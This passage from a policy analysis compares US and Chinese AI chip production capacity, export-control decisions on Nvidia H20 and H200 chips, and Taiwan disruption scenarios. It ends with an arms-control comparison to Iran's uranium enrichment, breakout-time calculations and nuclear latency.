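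TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona in all. It added the latest $100 billion in July 2026 for advanced packaging and at least four more fabs (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) puts the eventual total at six to more than ten fabs. That range is so wide that the plan isn't much use for forecasting output.

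The first fab is already large enough to matter, but much of its output goes into Apple products. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) gives a figure from which one can roughly estimate the wafers involved. Suppose each Apple chip is as big as the Huawei phone processor described earlier, so that 460 fit on a wafer, and that 90% work:

100 million chips ÷ (460 × 0.9) = about 240,000 wafers a year, or 20,000 a month

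The true number is probably lower, because some of Apple's chips are smaller. Still, the AI chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025. If TSMC used all of Apple's Arizona wafers for Blackwell dies instead, and two thirds of the dies worked, there would be enough dies for about 5 million chips a year. Each chip has the computing power of at least two H100s, so the total would be about 10 million H100-equivalents, more than 40% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. The Arizona fab can make these dies, as Nvidia and TSMC showed when they presented its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025.

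TSMC's Phoenix plant can't finish the AI chips it makes, because nearly all AI chip packaging still takes place in Taiwan. Chmura, an economic data firm, calculates that 94% of US imports of graphics processors came from Taiwan as of January 2026. A die made in Phoenix and packaged in Taiwan would count towards that 94% when it was shipped back to the US. Intel does some advanced packaging in New Mexico, but a designer can't move a chip from TSMC's process to Intel's without redesigning part of it.

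The United States makes little or no HBM. SK Hynix announced an HBM packaging plant in Indiana in 2024, with production planned for 2028, though its memory dies would still come from South Korea. Micron is building memory fabs in Idaho and said in 2025 that it would bring HBM packaging to the United States.

A finished chip needs all three inputs, so American production capacity by territory is close to zero in 2026, despite the Arizona wafers. China's is higher, since Huawei could make about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year without any foreign memory. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, but it could make fewer than China from start to finish at home.

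President Trump has said he expects the United States to have 50% of the chipmaking business by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026, expresses doubt that Taiwanese factories in America will make a meaningful difference soon enough, partly because of shortages of labour and water. For AI chips, the most important date is probably when large packaging and HBM plants open, since a third or fourth logic fab wouldn't help much without them.

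### If Taiwan's factories stopped

The choice of rule for assigning capacity to a country would matter most if China blockaded or invaded Taiwan. A blockade could keep finished chips from leaving the island and fuel from reaching its power stations. The fabs might restart after a blockade, but a war could destroy them. Either would almost stop the supply of new Nvidia and Google chips, apart from those already shipped.

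Installed chips would keep working during a blockade, so this case resembles the American freeze described earlier. If the United States and China started from their projected stocks for the end of 2026 and lost 10% of their chips each year, China would need about 16 years to catch up at Huawei's 2026 rate, and several years even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. China would therefore still be behind after a blockade of a year or two.

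The United States would quickly lose growth. If its computing power normally grows 2.6-fold a year, a one-year halt would leave it with about 40% of what it would otherwise have had.

If American companies lost their Taiwanese supply, they would still have dies from Arizona and memory from South Korea, provided the Korean plants could get supplies and ship their products safely. But the companies would lack packaging, and new packaging lines would probably take a year or two to set up. Apple, which would also have lost its Taiwanese supply, would want the same Arizona wafers.

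Losing TSMC would also cause problems for China. Most Oppo and Xiaomi phones use processors that TSMC makes for the chip designers Qualcomm and MediaTek. If those processors were unavailable, SMIC would come under pressure to make phone chips just when the government might want its wafers for AI. China seems to be planning for a future without TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using overseas fabs.

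If China gained control of Taiwan without a war, the fabs would be intact and would count as China's by territory. But the United States, Japan and the Netherlands could withhold machines, parts and software, so the veto rule would favour the United States. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, which reports on a tabletop exercise, found "generally no good options" for the United States after either a peaceful or a contested unification, because nobody had built alternative fabs in advance. It also found that dependence on Taiwan gives China a potential advantage.

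Estimates of the economic cost are enormous but are of little use for judging the effect on AI. The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* reports a Bloomberg Economics estimate from January 2024 and describes the replacement of Taiwan's chips as a key uncertainty. ITIF cites a US government working paper which estimated that a major disruption would raise American prices for logic chips by 59%. That figure is an average, and new units of a leading AI chip that only one company can make may not be available at any price.

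### Epoch AI's exposure study

In October 2026 Epoch AI published Daniel Carey's study *China is more exposed to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions than the US*, which appears at first to contradict the argument so far. According to Stewart's (2026) summary in *The Epoch Brief*, $15.20 of every $1,000 that China spends on final goods and services goes to chipmakers, compared with $5.70 for the United States, which makes China 2.7 times as exposed.

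Carey's method uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry in each country buys from every other. This makes it possible to count chips that are hidden inside other products. Suppose a $30,000 car contains $500 of chips that the carmaker bought directly, plus a dashboard with another $100 of chips inside. The car's total is $600, or $20 for every $1,000 spent. The standard calculation does this for the whole economy at once:

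x = (I − A)⁻¹ y

Here y is final spending on each industry's products, A lists the inputs each industry needs per dollar of output, I is the identity matrix, and x is the total output each industry must produce. The exposure is the chip industry's entry in x divided by total spending. The calculation requires tables that list chips separately from computers and other electronics, so the OECD paper *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* used new tables that do this.

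Epoch AI's 2.7-fold figure is a reasonable measure of how much an economy as a whole depends on chips. It covers every kind of chip, including those in cars and washing machines, and those China makes for itself. The figure isn't specific to Taiwan, and Epoch AI notes that Carey modelled a Taiwan shock separately.

The data are from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. American exposure had risen only from $4.90 in 2016 to $5.70. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the largest US technology companies' 2026 spending on computing clusters at $670 billion, about 2% of US GDP, or $20 for every $1,000. If only a third of that paid for chips in American data centres, AI chips alone would come to nearly $7, more than the $5.70 for all chips in 2022.

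For AI chips alone, the ranking almost certainly reverses. On the earlier projections, the United States added about 26 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and China about 2 million. The American economy is roughly one and a half times the size of China's, so the United States bought about eight times as much AI computing power relative to the size of its economy. Chinese buyers pay more for each unit, which would narrow the gap in dollars, but they probably don't pay eight times as much.

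A halt in Taiwanese chip production would cut off a larger share of America's AI chip supply than of China's. Nearly all new American AI chips depend on Taiwanese factories, whereas Chinese factories made the chips for about half of the computing power China added in 2026.

If the United States and its allies instead stopped all sales of chipmaking machines, parts and memory to China, Nvidia's production would continue and Huawei's would suffer.

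### Should allied factories count as one's own?

In an ordinary year, the best evidence for counting factories abroad as part of a country's capacity is where their chips go. Each year, American buyers have received most of the AI computing power made in Taiwan. If the US government had counted only factories on its own soil, it would have forecast almost no new chips for 2026 and been wrong by more than 20 million H100-equivalents.

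The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that TSMC falls within the American sphere of influence because it needs equipment from the United States and its allies. Washington has used that influence to keep advanced chips from China. The United States has no fully domestic alternative. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) concludes that self-sufficiency is not realistic for the US chip industry, and recommends second suppliers and mineral reserves instead.

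The main objection is that influence over a factory doesn't help if the factory can't operate. The AI Futures Project's argument shows that the United States can stop TSMC from supplying China, but not that it could get chips out of Taiwan during a blockade, when it would need them most.

Companies in allied countries also have their own interests. Samsung legally rushed HBM sales to China before US controls took full effect, so an American count that treated all of Samsung's output as allied supply would have been wrong about where much of it was going.

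Two figures for allied capacity, one for a normal year and one for a year without Taiwan, would be more useful than a single figure discounted for risk. If there was a 10% chance of losing access to Taiwan, the discount would turn Nvidia's 23 million into about 21 million. The United States would actually get either 23 million or very few, and the average hides the second case, which is the one a defence planner cares about.

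In a negotiation with China, even the territory rule would cause a dispute. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it would count the world's largest producer of advanced chips as Chinese. American negotiators would not accept that, and Chinese negotiators could hardly sign a table that listed Taiwan as a separate country. China would probably prefer the customer rule, which assigns most of TSMC's AI chips to the United States.

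## Selling chips to a rival, or leaving it to build factories

A government that measures its rival's AI strength by installed chips will want to sell it as few as possible. If it measures by production capacity, it may prefer to sell, because a country that can buy good foreign chips has less reason to build its own factories. Americans disagree about which policy to adopt toward China, and the US government has changed its policy more than once since April 2025.

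### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia designed the H20, a weak chip, for China. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 and approved it again in July, according to The Standard's *Uncertainty around Nvidia chip exports to Beijing*. China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. By October, Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the US think tank Institute for Progress.

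On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of a much better chip, the H200, and of AMD's MI325X, for a 25% fee, as JD Supra, a legal news site, reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on 15 January 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay any US customer's order
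- foundries will not divert capacity from similar or better chips for US users
- total shipments of that model to China will be at most half of total shipments to US users

The Bureau considered both installed chips and chipmaking capacity. It wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States".

The foundry condition protects the supply of logic wafers, which weren't scarce. American chip designers were short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, so two of them use almost enough for one B300, which has more than twice an H200's computing power. When memory is the limit, each new H200 made for China therefore deprives other buyers of about as much computing power as China gains. Only the condition about delayed orders covers this loss. The tradeoff doesn't apply to the H200s that Nvidia already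 had in its warehouses, since they needed no new memory.

Few chips reached China at first. Beijing approved a first batch in January, but in February the US State Department was holding up licences while it pushed for tougher restrictions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*. By May, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still described deliveries as negligible in July. In August, The Standard cited a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. The US had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000.

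Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

Two days later, a US House committee released licensing records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and the government had approved 879,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they don't show how many chips arrived.

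If all the approved chips were H200s, they would match Huawei's expected output for all of 2026. Selling China 3.4 million H200s would nearly double its projected stock. But under the 50% limit, Nvidia would first have had to ship 6.8 million H200s to American users, almost certainly more than they ever bought.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years against giving up the Chinese market. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding it "is a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department said controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*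 (2026). Trump also mentioned jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

These arguments are mainly about American industry. The argument about Chinese capacity, which IFP describes but rejects, is that every Nvidia chip sold in China takes a sale from Huawei. Huawei would then earn less, order fewer wafers and have less reason to pay for new production lines.

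Even a small slowdown could eventually cancel out a sale. Suppose a sale pushes China's whole expansion back by one month. By any later date, China will have missed one month of output at the rate it would otherwise have reached by then. So the delay needed to cancel out the sale is:

delay in years = computing power sold ÷ rival's yearly output at the later date

A sale of 879,000 H200s to China would leave it with more chips overall unless the sale also delayed the expansion of its own chipmaking. If China would otherwise be making about 1 million H100-equivalents a year in 2028, the delay would have to be almost 11 months to offset the sale by then. If it would otherwise be making 15 million a year in 2030, as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, a delay of three weeks would be enough. An effect that small would be hard to detect, let alone rule out.

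But China would have the extra chips in the meantime. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from a law and economics research centre, argues that the choice depends on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance between countries. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be that powerful by 2026 or 2027 and favoured strict chip controls. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thought the restrictions would help China win in the long term, unless AI "does something in the short-term".

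ICLE also describes technology analyst Ben Thompson's argument that China has a reason to avoid a war over Taiwan as long as it depends on TSMC's factories, which a war would probably damage. If the US stops China from buying TSMC's chips, China has less to lose from a war.

### Would Huawei make fewer chips?

IFP's main reply is that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand anyway. In any one year:

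Chinese output = the smaller of (Chinese production capacity) and (total demand − foreign chips sold)

Suppose Chinese companies want 4 million H100-equivalents in a year and Chinese factories can make 1 million. The United States could sell them up to 3 million without taking orders away from Chinese factories, because the sales would only make up for the shortage.

The rise in Chinese AI chip prices in 2026 is good evidence of a shortage, and Nvidia's chips have also become more expensive in China. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China at the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

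This answers the claim about this year's output better than the claim about future capacity, because high prices give Chinese chipmakers more money to expand. Huawei's suppliers can't use that money to buy advanced lithography machines, which the Netherlands won't sell them, but it could help with memory. The memory maker CXMT earns more from ordinary memory than from HBM, but if a shortage of Nvidia chips lets Huawei charge more, Huawei can offer CXMT a better price for HBM. So demand could affect the supply of HBM, China's scarcest input, even if it has little effect on the other inputs.

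IFP's second reply is that Beijing will create demand for Chinese chips whatever the US does. Beijing could keep foreign chips out of critical infrastructure. Reuters reported that Chinese officials have also discussed making companies buy a quota of domestic chips before they can import any. SemiAnalysis expects similar pressure on CXMT. If Beijing guarantees the orders, Nvidia's sales make much less difference to what Chinese chipmakers decide to build.

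IFP also estimated how selling China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip too powerful to qualify under the later H200 rule, could affect the American lead. With no sales and no smuggling, IFP expected US companies to acquire 31 times as much new AI computing power as Chinese companies in 2026. With B30A sales, it expected them to acquire about four times as much.

The 31-fold figure is a poor baseline, because stopping sales doesn't stop smuggling. In IFP's scenario with no legal sales but 4% of American-designed chips smuggled into China, the lead is 11-fold. A fall from 11-fold to 4-fold is still large. These ratios compare one year's new chips, so the lead in installed chips would change more slowly.

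Sales can also take chips away from American buyers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that more Nvidia chips for China "means fewer Nvidia chips for U.S. firms", according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*. He is probably right about newly made chips, because memory is sold out.

### Why 600,000 chips are in Hong Kong

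Two people told Reuters in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China. According to AsiaOne, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, but Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports.

The two governments' conflicting rules may explain why the chips ended up in Hong Kong. Washington wanted the chips used in China, while Beijing wanted most of them kept outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers. Hong Kong meets both demands because it counts as part of China under US export rules but lies outside the mainland's customs border.

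Chinese regulators told companies they could use Nvidia's H200 chips in Hong Kong, The Standard reported. But Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

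The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If each H200 sold for $30,000, the $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October would amount to only about 80,000 chips. Nvidia may not have recorded the chips in storage as sold, or Reuters' sources may have overstated the number.

If the figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong would add about 15% to China's projected stock of computing power at the end of 2026, and Huawei would need around eight months to make as much. At least for now, Beijing seems willing to forgo these chips to protect its own chipmakers.

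China isn't refusing foreign chips altogether. In July, the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to run finished models on Chinese chips where possible. This split makes sense if the aim is self-sufficiency. Companies get foreign chips for training, where Chinese chips are furthest behind, partly because Huawei's software is unreliable. Huawei gets the rest of the market, which gives its engineers more chances to find and fix faults.

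Beijing may have other motives. IFP suggested in 2025 that China was refusing weaker chips to bargain for better ones, and Chinese officials may really believe that Nvidia's chips are a security risk. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, for over $35 billion. If Beijing lets those cards in, dependence on Nvidia can't be its only objection.

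IFP expected China's restrictions on chip imports to be short-lived because the country needed the chips too badly. Beijing was still restricting imports a year later, so that forecast looks wrong so far. The mistake still supports IFP's larger point that Beijing will protect its chipmakers even when that requires large sacrifices. American officials had noticed the problem by January 2026, when White House adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

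### Controls on chips and controls on machines

The United States doesn't have to treat chips and chipmaking machines the same way. Thompson would sell China finished chips but tighten controls on the equipment for making advanced ones. IFP would restrict both, and would bar all sales to China of immersion lithography machines, the older type that SMIC uses for its advanced chips. The four possible combinations would probably have these effects:

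| US policy | China's installed stock next year | China's production capacity after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Sell chips, withhold machines | Larger | Small, and smaller still if sales take customers from Huawei |
| Withhold both | Smallest | Small, though Chinese companies have every reason to expand |
| Sell both | Larger | Large |
| Withhold chips, sell machines | Small at first | Largest |

Withholding AI chips from China while selling it chipmaking machines is the worst long-run policy for the United States, because it gives China both a reason to build chip factories and the means to do it.

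Chip controls quickly limit how many AI chips a rival can put into service, but smuggling and renting chips abroad make the controls hard to enforce.

Lithography machines are much harder to smuggle than AI chips. Only a few companies make them, each machine is enormous, and customers need the maker's parts and engineers to keep it running. But equipment controls work slowly, because factories can keep using the machines they already have.

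SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, before the US began its broad controls and without any extreme ultraviolet machines. According to an analysis by Gregory Allen that ICLE cites, SMIC had planned to make hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, but the controls held it to the low tens of thousands. That tenfold difference in output probably matters more than whether SMIC could make a 7-nanometre chip at all.

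Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) fall somewhere in between. Memory is a component, so cutting it off can reduce output from existing factories, but Huawei's stockpile delayed most of the effect of the December 2024 controls for more than a year.

One weakness in Thompson's position is that if refusing to sell chips encourages China to make its own, refusing to sell machines should encourage it to make those too. He could reply that advanced lithography machines are much harder to copy, which is supported by Epoch AI's expectation that China won't have its own until after 2030. But then the case for selling chips depends on how difficult each product is to make, and Huawei's shortages of memory and good dies suggest that AI chips are difficult too.

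Equipment controls also cost allies money. ASML made 29% of its 2023 sales in China, so the Netherlands has a strong reason to resist tighter rules. American toolmakers warned that the controls would ruin them, but SemiAnalysis found that sales to other customers made up for the lost sales within a few quarters.

After a classified briefing, House committee chairmen Crawford and Mast (2026) said in *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* that controls on chipmaking equipment and AI chips had strengthened the American lead. They credited the two kinds of control together, so their statement doesn't help in choosing between them.

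### What would settle the argument

Nobody can directly observe what Chinese chipmakers would have built if Nvidia had sold more or fewer chips to China. But if sales slow the growth of Chinese chipmaking capacity, large sales should have visible effects. Huawei would have unsold chips or cut its prices. Within a year or so, SMIC and CXMT would cancel or postpone orders for new machines, and CXMT would move wafers from HBM back to ordinary memory.

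The best past test is probably 2024, when Nvidia sold China nearly a million H20s while Huawei was building up its huge stockpile of foreign dies and memory. This is evidence against the idea that selling chips to China reduces its efforts to make its own, but it isn't very strong, because the H20s added little computing power and Huawei might have tried even harder without them.

The H200 could have been a much better test, because it was good enough to take many of Huawei's customers. But Beijing let in so few that Chinese chipmakers hardly had to compete with it. The chipmakers' higher prices in 2026 show that demand exceeded supply, but we can't tell from them what would have happened if 879,000 H200s had arrived.

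US policy reversals make it harder to interpret any test of whether selling chips to China slows its construction of chip factories. A Chinese company that lost access to Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and regained it in July has good reason to keep a domestic supplier, even if it can buy many Nvidia chips today. Sales might slow factory construction only if buyers expected them to continue for years, and no recent US policy has lasted long enough to create that expectation.

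If Beijing releases the chips in Hong Kong, researchers could track Huawei's prices and CXMT's machine orders over the following year. But they would have to account for the timing, because Beijing would probably let the chips in when Chinese factories had already sold everything they could make and imports would do the least harm to domestic production.

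## How arms control has counted the ability to produce weapons

Governments argued about whether to count factories as well as weapons long before AI chips existed. In 1922 the main naval powers limited their warships but not their shipyards. A treaty first proposed in the 1990s would stop countries from making material for nuclear bombs but might let them keep what they already have. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited both the country's stock of enriched uranium and the centrifuges that could add to it, and its negotiators combined the two into a single number, breakout time.

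### Enrichment work and breakout time

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and a standard bomb needs about 90%. Iran raises the percentage, a process called enrichment, with centrifuges that spin uranium gas fast enough to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, by a former US nuclear security official.

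Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. The work depends on the concentration of uranium-235 in the starting material (the feed), in the product, and in the depleted uranium left over (the tails):

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

where V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) ÷ x)

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are their concentrations. Once the work is known, breakout time is simple to calculate:

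breakout time = enrichment work still needed for one bomb ÷ work the installed centrifuges can do in a year

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% contains that much.

The Washington Institute, a US think tank, works through an example with centrifuges that can do 6,000 SWU a year. Making a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from uranium already enriched to 19.75% takes 17.7 SWU. The centrifuges could therefore make 338 kg a year, containing 305 kg of uranium-235, which is enough for about 12 bombs.

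The table gives the time for one bomb with the same centrifuges and three different starting materials, assuming tails of 0.4%.

| Starting material | Feed per kg of 90% uranium | Work per kg of 90% uranium | Time for one bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 288 kg | 170.4 SWU | 9½ months |
| 3.67% enriched | 27 kg | 63.3 SWU | 3½ months |
| 19.75% enriched | 4.6 kg | 17.7 SWU | 1 month |

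Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early, when centrifuges have to process a huge amount of uranium to extract a little uranium-235. By the time uranium reaches 19.75% enrichment, about nine tenths of the work needed to reach 90% is done. A stock of partly enriched uranium therefore represents past work, much as Huawei's stockpile of memory and dies does, although AI has no agreed equivalent of the amount of material needed for one bomb.

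Iran Watch, which tracks Iran's weapons programmes, estimated how long a secret plant with 3,132 centrifuges would need to make fuel for five bombs. It would take 15 days starting from uranium enriched to 60%, 153 days from uranium enriched to 5% and 496 days from natural uranium. An inspector who counted only the centrifuges could therefore misjudge the time needed by a factor of 33.

### The Iran deal's two limits

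Before the 2015 deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and 12,000 kg of enriched uranium, some of it enriched to nearly 20%. According to Defense One, American negotiators were instructed to lengthen Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade. The deal limited Iran to 300 kg of uranium gas, enriched to no more than 3.67%, and to 5,060 working centrifuges of its oldest type.

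A rough calculation shows why the deal needed both limits. Iran Watch estimates from Iran's past production that each old centrifuge does 0.8 SWU a year. The permitted 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, enough for roughly a quarter of a bomb. Iran would have to make the rest from natural uranium.

| Centrifuges | Breakout time with plenty of 3.67% uranium | Breakout time with only 300 kg |
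|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 1.4 months | 3.1 months |
| 5,060 | 5.2 months | 11.7 months |

Neither limit alone would have kept Iran close to a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. No limit on the stock could have done so, because even with no enriched uranium, 19,000 centrifuges could have made a bomb's worth from natural uranium in under four months. A limit on centrifuges alone could have worked only by cutting Iran to about 2,200 of them. The deal let Iran keep more than twice that number because Iran gave up most of its stock.

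Albright and Burkhard used a more detailed model in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, which allows for centrifuges that break or work badly and for the time Iran would need to reinstall the ones it had removed. They estimated a breakout time of 2.2 months just before the deal took effect in January 2016 and 12.4 months just after, close to the US government's figure of a year.

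But the 12.4-month estimate, and so the full year of warning that was the deal's best-known achievement, depended on the assumption that Iran would leave its best centrifuges in storage. The deal had put about 1,000 of a newer type, the IR-2m, in a warehouse. Each could do about 3.6 SWU a year, so together they had almost as much capacity as the 5,060 older machines that Iran was allowed to run. If Iran reinstalled them, which Albright and Burkhard thought likely, breakout time would fall to seven or eight months. The US Department of Energy left them out of its calculation.

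President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. According to *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025), Iran began to exceed the limits on enrichment level and stockpile size in 2019, then stopped observing the limit on centrifuges in January 2020. It reached 20% enrichment in January 2021 and 60% that April.

| Date | Estimated time to make bomb material |
|---|---|
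| Late 2013 | 1 to 1.6 months for one bomb |
| Just before the deal took effect | 2.2 months for one bomb |
| January 2016, under the deal | 12.4 months for one bomb, or 7 to 8 with the stored centrifuges |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months for one bomb |
| May 2025 | About a week for five bombs |

The first four estimates come from Albright and Burkhard, and the last from Lincy and Milhollin, who assume somewhat less uranium per bomb.

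Iran's growing stock of enriched uranium shortened its breakout time more than its new centrifuges did. By May 2025 its main plants could do about 47,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, roughly 12 times as much as under the 2015 nuclear deal. Over the same period, the enrichment work still needed for one bomb fell about 30-fold, from 3,900 SWU to about 130, because Iran could start from uranium already enriched to 60%. Centrifuges had produced that uranium, so capacity Iran used in 2022 was still shortening its breakout time in 2025.

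Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. By November 2026, inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites and Iran had not accounted for its highly enriched uranium, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

### What breakout time leaves out

Simple breakout calculations assume that every centrifuge works perfectly. The Washington Institute calls this unlikely, even without the foreign sabotage that has often hit Iran's programme. Albright and Burkhard warn that these calculations seriously underestimate the time Iran would need. They aim to estimate a realistic worst case, which is the shortest time consistent with what is known about Iran's equipment.

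The estimated breakout time also depends on how much uranium a bomb needs. Lincy and Milhollin assume that a finished weapon contains 16 kg of uranium metal, which requires 20 kg of uranium because some is lost in manufacturing. They also cite experts who think 7 kg would be enough for a weapon slightly weaker than the Hiroshima bomb. Using the smaller amount would cut the estimate by more than half, even if Iran's uranium stock and centrifuges stayed the same.

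A bigger omission is that breakout time doesn't include building the bomb. Enriched uranium comes out of the centrifuges as a gas. Technicians have to turn it into metal, shape it, and fit it into a device with explosives that fire at exactly the right moment. When breakout time was a year, this omission mattered less, because Iran could do much of the other work while it enriched the uranium. By 2025, enrichment had become one of the fastest steps. According to The Express Tribune (2026), US intelligence agencies estimated before the June strikes that Iran would need three to six months to make the material and build a bomb. After the strikes, they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year.

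So a fall in breakout time from two weeks to one would have brought Iran hardly any closer to a working weapon, but it could still have mattered to inspectors. They can watch a large enrichment plant more easily than the small, hard-to-find workshops where bombs can be made. If Iran could finish enriching between two inspections, they might miss their last good chance to detect the effort. Lincy and Milhollin point out that inspectors had already lost their daily access to Iran's main enrichment plants.

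Secret plants are even harder to count. A hall for 3,000 centrifuges would cover about 32,000 square feet, and Iran Watch notes that a plant with 1,000 would fit into two and a half basketball courts. The IAEA has been unable to monitor Iran's production of centrifuges since early 2021. If, over the next four years, Iran made 10% more centrifuges than it installed at known sites, it would have had more than 1,300 left over.

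On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Nobody outside Iran can now calculate the country's breakout time with any confidence, because its stock of enriched uranium and number of working centrifuges are unknown.

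Lincy and Milhollin add that no country has ever used inspected plants to rush to build a bomb. A state that tried would risk an attack on those plants before it finished. Breakout time is therefore an estimate for an event that has never happened. Long breakout times may be part of the reason it hasn't, since they give other governments more time to respond.

### What the ability to build a bomb is worth

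Many countries could build nuclear weapons but have not. Researchers call this ability nuclear latency. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan defines the latency question as how quickly a government could develop a weapon if it chose to. He argues that political scientists have often ignored the technical factors that determine the answer, and technical experts the political ones. The question would still matter if every country gave up its nuclear weapons, because some might be able to rebuild them in weeks and others only in years. The economist Thomas Schelling thought a crisis in such a world could turn into a race to rearm.

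Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach described their dataset of nuclear latency in *Almost Nuclear* (2015). They counted a country as latent if it had a plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, the other main bomb material, from used reactor fuel. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries had at least one such plant, and 10 of them went on to build nuclear weapons.

About two thirds of the countries with the capacity, 21 in all, stopped short of a bomb. This doesn't show that latency is harmless, because some of them never wanted a bomb, while others gave up under pressure, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The dataset includes laboratories as well as industrial plants, so one country on the list could be years closer to a weapon than another.

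Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, try to separate these cases. They reserve "latency" for countries whose peaceful programmes happen to give them useful skills and equipment, and which would typically need more than two years to build a bomb. A hedging state has deliberately kept the option open and is more than six months from having a bomb. A threshold state could have at least one device within about three to six months of deciding to build it. They judge how close a country is by its bomb material, weapon design, delivery vehicles such as missiles, military organisation and political strategy. Analysts usually measure only bomb material because it is the easiest to observe and count, but Levite and Dalton say this can produce very misleading results.

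A country can gain a good deal from being close to building a nuclear bomb. Sweden explored nuclear weapons in the 1950s and obtained civilian nuclear cooperation and a tacit promise of American protection. Italy gave up a joint project with France and Germany and received a part in NATO's nuclear sharing. A country that is close to a bomb can also threaten to build one if it is attacked. It can do all this without clearly breaking the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most countries to make or acquire nuclear weapons but does not forbid the ability to make them. Levite and Dalton explain that many countries would not have joined otherwise, because they wanted to keep the option of building weapons in an emergency. Members can withdraw at 90 days' notice.

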